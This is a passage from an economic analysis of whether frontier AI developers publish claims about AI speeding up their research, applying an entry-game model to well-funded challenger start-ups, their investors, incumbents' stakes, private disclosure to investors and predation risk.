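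A study of speedup claims could avoid some of these problems by examining individual decisions instead of industry averages. If incumbents are jointly keeping quiet, a company with good news should become more likely to publish soon after a rival's claim attracts a new competitor. If they are mainly hiding information from one another, the rival's claim should make much less difference (derived). The study would have to rule out that both companies published because a new generation of models had just given them something to report.

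## How well-funded challengers change the prediction

The entry game has one undecided entrant that knows only what the incumbent publishes. The companies most eager to compete with the frontier developers in 2026 fit that description badly. They are *challengers*, meaning entrants that have already raised money to compete at the frontier. Many of their founders worked for incumbents, and incumbents own shares in several of them.

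| Challenger | Raised so far | Latest round | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million | May 2026 | AI that improves itself |
| Mirendil | $1.2 billion | November 2026 | AI agents that do AI research, for other organisations to use |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | December 2026 | Automated experiments, starting with machine learning |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 2026 | AI that learns from experience instead of human data |
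| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | About $8 billion | July 2026 | Powerful and robustly aligned AI |

*Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) covers Recursive's launch. Mirendil raised $200 million in June. It raised another $1 billion in November, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, announced Discovery Loop's total on December 2 in *Our Seed Round* (2026). The other two totals come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Most of SSI's money came from the chipmaker Nvidia, which did not disclose the amount. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) put it at $5 billion.

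### Money already spent

An entrant ignores money it has spent and cannot recover, and compares its expected profit only with what it still has to spend. The next table applies this to the two-type example, in which the entrant earns 20 after good news and nothing after bad news, and the prior is 0.4 (derived).

| Total entry cost | Already spent | Still to spend | What incumbents do with good news |
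|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | Withhold |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | Withhold about 81% of the time |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | Publish |
| 22 | 0 | 22 | Publish |
| 22 | 5 | 17 | Withhold |

Spending lowers the entrant's remaining cost of entry, which moves it left on the U-shaped curve. If entry initially costs 12, the incumbent discloses more as the entrant spends. If entry initially costs 22, the first 5 units of spending make the incumbent disclose less, because good news could now attract an entrant that would otherwise have stayed out regardless of what it read.

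A challenger that hasn't yet spent its money could still turn to another business. Recursive has given up that choice for most of its funding. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reports that it committed about two-thirds of the total to a multi-year contract with Amazon's cloud business. But $410 million is about 4% of $10 billion, the low end of the earlier estimate for matching the leaders. In the example, an entrant facing a cost of 12 must spend a third of it before silence starts to fail. The same share of $10 billion is about $3.3 billion, and only SSI has raised that much (derived).

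Some challengers may enter even when the expected profit doesn't justify it. Recursive's founders started the company to build self-improving AI, and they would probably keep trying whatever Anthropic published. Suppose the challenger enters regardless with probability *c* and otherwise follows the usual rule. At an entry cost of 12, investors pay 76 − 30*c* for a silent company and 70 for one that publishes good news, so silence is better only if *c* is below 20%. If entry did twice as much damage, the limit would be 60% (derived).

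A challenger that is certain to enter can still use what the incumbent publishes. The incumbent therefore weighs the capital-market gain against the cost of helping a competitor, much as it would with an existing rival. In the example, it publishes good news unless helping the challenger would cost it more than 24 (derived). Committed challengers thus make it safer to publish a bare speedup figure, but they don't make it safer to publish the method behind it.

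### Founders who already know

Incumbents that stay silent can hide little about whether AI is useful in research from challengers founded by their former employees. Mirendil's chief technology officer, Harsh Mehta, built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automating research, according to *Investing in Mirendil* (Bornstein and Aubakirova, 2026). Bornstein and Aubakirova work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs Mirendil. Another investor in the company, Hamid (2026), writes in *Mirendil* that Mehta's co-founder Behnam Neyshabur co-led an Anthropic team that was trying to build an AI scientist. Discovery Loop's four founders came from Google, and SSI's Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist.

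Suppose that entry costs 12 and that the entrant already knows the incumbent's news with probability *i*. An informed entrant comes in whenever the news is good, whether or not the incumbent publishes it. Investors can't tell which silent companies will attract one, so they spread the expected loss across all of them and value each at 76 − 12*i*. A company with good news should publish once *i* exceeds 50% (derived), compared with 20% for a committed entrant. The threshold is higher because an informed entrant doesn't enter against companies with bad news, so silent companies lose less on average.

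If an informed entrant comes in only when the news is good, its entry also reveals to investors what the incumbent withheld. When researchers leave a laboratory and raise money to automate AI research, investors may reasonably infer that the laboratory's own attempts were promising (derived).

The founders' knowledge goes out of date, however. Neyshabur and Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*), before Anthropic trained the models behind most of its published figures. Sutskever left OpenAI more than a year and a half before they left Anthropic. Former employees of one company may also know little about results at the others. The founders could therefore still learn something from a current speedup figure, though much less than a newcomer would.

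Challengers can also run their own experiments. Mirendil reported in October that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a model from scratch in three and a half months. The computing cost less than $10 million, and agents wrote more than 99% of the code. In the example with an entry cost of 12, an entrant would pay up to 3.2 to learn a silent incumbent's news, because it would make a net profit of 8 in the 40% of cases where the news is good. That is more than a quarter of the entry cost, or about $2.7 billion if entry costs $10 billion, so a $10 million experiment is worth running even if it reveals only a little (derived). Such an experiment can't show how much agents speed up work on the largest models, which an incumbent's claim might reveal.

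Incumbents have more control over their products than over what former staff remember. Bornstein and Aubakirova write that AI companies have little economic reason to let competitors use their research platforms, and that Anthropic blocked advanced AI research when it released its Fable 5 model.

### When an incumbent owns part of the challenger

Google and its parent, Alphabet, have invested in at least four of the five challengers. Alphabet's venture fund GV co-led Recursive's round, Google joined Mirendil's November round and Ineffable's round, and Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop. An incumbent that owns part of an entrant recovers, through its stake, some of what it loses to that entrant.

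The amount the incumbent recovers depends on the size of its stake and on whether the entry cost has already been paid. In the two-type example, entry costs the incumbent 30 and publishing good news gains it 24. If the entrant has already paid its costs, a 30% stake in its profit of 20 is worth 6, which reduces the net harm to 24, so the incumbent breaks even by publishing. If the owners still have to cover an entry cost of 12, only 8 of profit is left to share, and the incumbent would need a 75% stake to recover the same 6 (derived).

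Alphabet's stakes are probably smaller than either figure. Investors valued Recursive at $4 billion before investing, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*. Their $650 million brought the valuation to the reported $4.65 billion, so the round's investors together received about 14% of the company (derived). Alphabet has not disclosed its share of Discovery Loop, according to Trading Center's *Alphabet nel round da 1,2 miliardi di Discovery Loop*. Alphabet also provides Discovery Loop's computing power for the first year, according to FutureSearch. Google sells cloud computing to Mirendil as well, so it earns revenue from a challenger's growth in addition to any gain on its shares.

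A small stake can become valuable if the challenger succeeds. Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic by October 2025 (Alba, Ludlow and Metz, 2025, *Google to supply AI chips to Anthropic in multibillion-dollar deal*). Its holding is now worth more than $100 billion, though part of that may come from later purchases.

These investments should make Google more willing than other incumbents to publish news that might attract entrants (derived). But Google has said less about speedups than Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which is a named investor in these challengers. This suggests that owning part of a challenger is not enough to make a company disclose speedups, at least when it has little need of outside capital.

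### Paying for the next round

Together, the five challengers have raised about $12 billion, which is close to the lowest estimate of what a single company would need to match the leaders. FutureSearch's median forecasts of total funds raised by the end of 2028 are $12.5 billion for SSI, $6.5 billion for Discovery Loop and $4.5 billion for Ineffable. A challenger that wants to reach the frontier will therefore have to go back to investors, perhaps several times, and although it is committed to starting, it could still stop before it gets there.

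Each new funding round resembles the entry game, with the challenger's investors as the undecided entrant (derived). In the example, investors will pay at most 8 to finish the job if they have learned nothing, but up to 20 if they have read good news. A speedup claim could therefore help a challenger raise money it would not otherwise get, which restores some of incumbents' reason to stay silent.

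Many of these investors have sources of information besides public claims. Kleiner Perkins backs both Mirendil and Discovery Loop, and Andreessen Horowitz backs both Mirendil and SSI. Khosla Ventures, whose founder was an early investor in OpenAI, co-led Discovery Loop's round. Investors with stakes in several laboratories may hear about research results privately, so a public claim would change their minds less (derived).

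Anthropic's essay on AI building itself cannot have caused the investment in Recursive, because the essay appeared in June 2026 and the company announced its completed round in May. Recursive's founder, Richard Socher, was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in January, at a valuation of about $4 billion, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). By April, investors had offered more than Recursive was seeking. Mirendil announced its first round on June 24, but its investors had probably been negotiating for some time.

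The incumbents' claims could have helped challengers raise later rounds. Early reports in August put Discovery Loop's first round at "hundreds of millions" of dollars, and the total had reached $1.2 billion by December. OpenAI and Anthropic both published research figures in between, Anthropic in its prospectus. But the same main funders were already backing Discovery Loop in August, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) announced then. Mirendil closed its second round after publishing its own training result, which gave investors a reason to pay more that was unrelated to Anthropic or OpenAI.

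A wider count also shows no sign of a surge. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese article from mid-October, found that investors had put more than $5 billion into self-improvement start-ups since January, including more than $3 billion in the previous six months. These totals imply that about $2 billion came before mid-April, at roughly the same monthly rate as afterwards. The count is incomplete and a few huge rounds dominate it, so it could easily hide a moderate effect.

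A better test would compare funding for self-improvement start-ups with funding for other AI start-ups in the weeks after each claim (derived). If both rose equally, general enthusiasm for AI would be the simpler explanation.

### Are the backers betting against self-improving AI?

FutureSearch argues that people who fund these new laboratories do not believe in self-improving AI, whatever the laboratories say. OpenAI and Anthropic are already trying to automate their research, with far more money and computing power than the challengers have. If they succeed soon, they will reach the most powerful AI first. On this view, an investment in a challenger pays off only if current methods stop improving and the challenger has time to catch up.

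FutureSearch forecasts when each company will first have a frontier model. Its median dates are April 2031 for SSI, October 2036 for Ineffable and January 2038 for Discovery Loop. The ranges are very wide, from November 2027 to July 2039 for SSI and from 2029 to never for the other two.

If FutureSearch is right, a credible speedup claim is bad news for the challengers' investors and makes it harder for the challengers to raise their next funding round. A competitor that is ten years away also reduces an incumbent's present value only slightly. Both points favour disclosure (derived).

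The investors describe their reasons very differently. GV says it backed Recursive because AI is code and AI can now write code, so the self-improvement loop can be closed. Hamid, of Kleiner Perkins, sees "real signs of models doing meaningful AI research" and calls that loop Mirendil's product. These are promotional statements from the companies' shareholders, whereas FutureSearch infers beliefs from where the money goes.

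That inference has a gap, because investors can profit from a challenger that never reaches the frontier. Bornstein and Aubakirova accept that the big laboratories' advantage is compounding, and they back Mirendil to sell research tools to everyone else. FutureSearch itself expects Discovery Loop mainly to use frontier models, not produce them. Investors may also be able to sell their shares long before anyone knows who won. Mirendil was valued at about $1 billion in June and was reportedly in talks at $5 billion by September.

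The same speedup claim could therefore have opposite effects on different challengers. It could discourage investors in a company that plans to match the leaders, while helping Mirendil convince customers that automated research works (derived). Mirendil would benefit more because the incumbents do not share their own research platforms.

### What the challengers publish

Challengers need investors and have competitors of their own, so they face the same disclosure decision as incumbents. Discovery Loop chose to disclose a bold claim, with Jeff Dean writing that each member of its team is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). He referred to "several metrics" but gave no data. The company also says it has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which agents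 try to improve its models and infrastructure.

Trading Center notes that outsiders cannot reproduce the productivity comparison, and that the number of loops measures activity rather than useful results. The tenfold figure also combines any effect of automation with the company's other advantages. Discovery Loop chose its 43 employees from thousands of applicants, and they work without the bureaucracy of a large company, so they might be unusually productive even without AI.

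Dean made the claim when he announced that the round had closed, so the announcement came too late to attract that money. The claim may help the company raise its next round, or attract customers, since the company has begun to share early results with a small group of firms. It may also help with hiring. The entry game does not include potential employees, but a claim that impresses them could be worth publishing even if it brings in no capital (derived).

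SSI keeps its research private, but Nvidia said it decided to partner with the company after receiving unusual access to that research, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. SSI avoided the entry game's conflict between two audiences by showing its work privately to one large investor. This could give it the capital-market gain at little proprietary cost, as long as Nvidia kept what it saw confidential (derived).

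Outsiders still learned something from Nvidia's decision to invest after looking at the research. That signal is weaker than an ordinary investor's would be, because the deal also gives Nvidia a large customer for its chips (derived).

Private disclosure works best with a few large investors. Discovery Loop has more than 200 individual investors, which would make a secret harder to keep. Listed companies have even less freedom, because American rules restrict them from giving important information to selected investors before the public. Anthropic could show its results to a few investors in confidence much more easily before November 2026 than it can now. Its listing should therefore make it more likely either to publish a speedup or to tell no investor about it (derived).

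### Hiding weakness from a stronger competitor

A challenger may also stay silent because it fears *predation* by an incumbent, which means cutting prices or spending heavily to force a competitor out of the market. Bernard (2016) studies this risk in *Is the risk of product market predation a cost of disclosure?* Predation works best against a competitor that is short of money, so such a company has reason to hide its accounts.

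Bernard gives the example of Quidsi, which ran Diapers.com and had about $300 million in annual sales by 2010. Amazon cut its diaper prices by a third that year. Quidsi's founder calculated that Amazon would lose $100 million on diapers in three months, but Quidsi could not raise the money to keep competing and sold itself to Amazon.

The study uses a change in German law. Private companies with limited liability had been required to publish accounts since 1987, but the authorities barely enforced the rule and most companies ignored it. After a law enacted in November 2006 introduced serious penalties, companies that had been hiding their accounts published them, and Bernard could see which kinds of company had not published when doing so was effectively optional.

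Companies with more debt and less cash than others in their industry were more likely to have hidden their accounts, and the relationship grew steeper as financial strain increased. It was also stronger where predation was a greater danger, such as when a company was smaller or less profitable than its competitors or had a publicly listed competitor. Bernard found no such pattern in Britain, which had no similar change in enforcement. After the German companies were forced to publish, financial strain was generally associated with worse performance among those that had previously hidden their accounts than among those that hadn't. These comparisons make fear of predation a plausible motive for hiding accounts, although Bernard did not observe competitors reading the accounts and attacking.

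For AI challengers, the finding concerns money more than research speed. A company should announce a large funding round, because it shows that the company can survive predation, and say less when its cash runs low (derived). Fear of predation is an unlikely reason for SSI's secrecy, because SSI is the best funded of the five and its largest investment is public. Recursive has revealed more about its financial limits, since anyone can subtract its Amazon contract from its funding and see that it had about $240 million left for everything else.

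Even before a challenger has a product to undercut, an incumbent could outbid it for researchers or computing power, or restrict its access to the incumbent's models. Mirendil's platform runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside its own and open-source ones, so a challenger like Mirendil may risk more by publishing its list of suppliers than by publishing its speedup (derived).

### Entrants or incumbents in China

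Chinese developers of open-weight models are hard to classify as either incumbents or challengers. They already sell access to their models, and companies elsewhere build on those models. Bornstein and Aubakirova say Chinese models currently fill the gap left by a shortage of other frontier open models. Whether their developers count as incumbents depends on how close to the best a model must be to qualify as "frontier".

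Huxiu reports that Alibaba, Xiaomi, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), ByteDance and Tencent are already working on AI that improves AI. For predicting disclosure, they are best treated as existing rivals. An American incumbent could not keep them out of the market by hiding a speedup, but it still has reason to hide a method they could use (derived).

China also has new challengers that are closer to the entrant in the model. One of them, 超衍智能, raised nearly 400 million yuan in two rounds within three months of its founding. Shanghai's state-backed Future Industry Fund has invested in several such companies. Britain's Sovereign AI fund has similarly invested in Ineffable.

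A government may accept a lower return than a private investor would, because it wants a developer of its own. If it pays 5 toward the entry cost and asks for nothing back, the effect is the same as if the entrant had already spent 5. Incumbents should then publish more if entry costs 12, but less if it costs 22 (derived).
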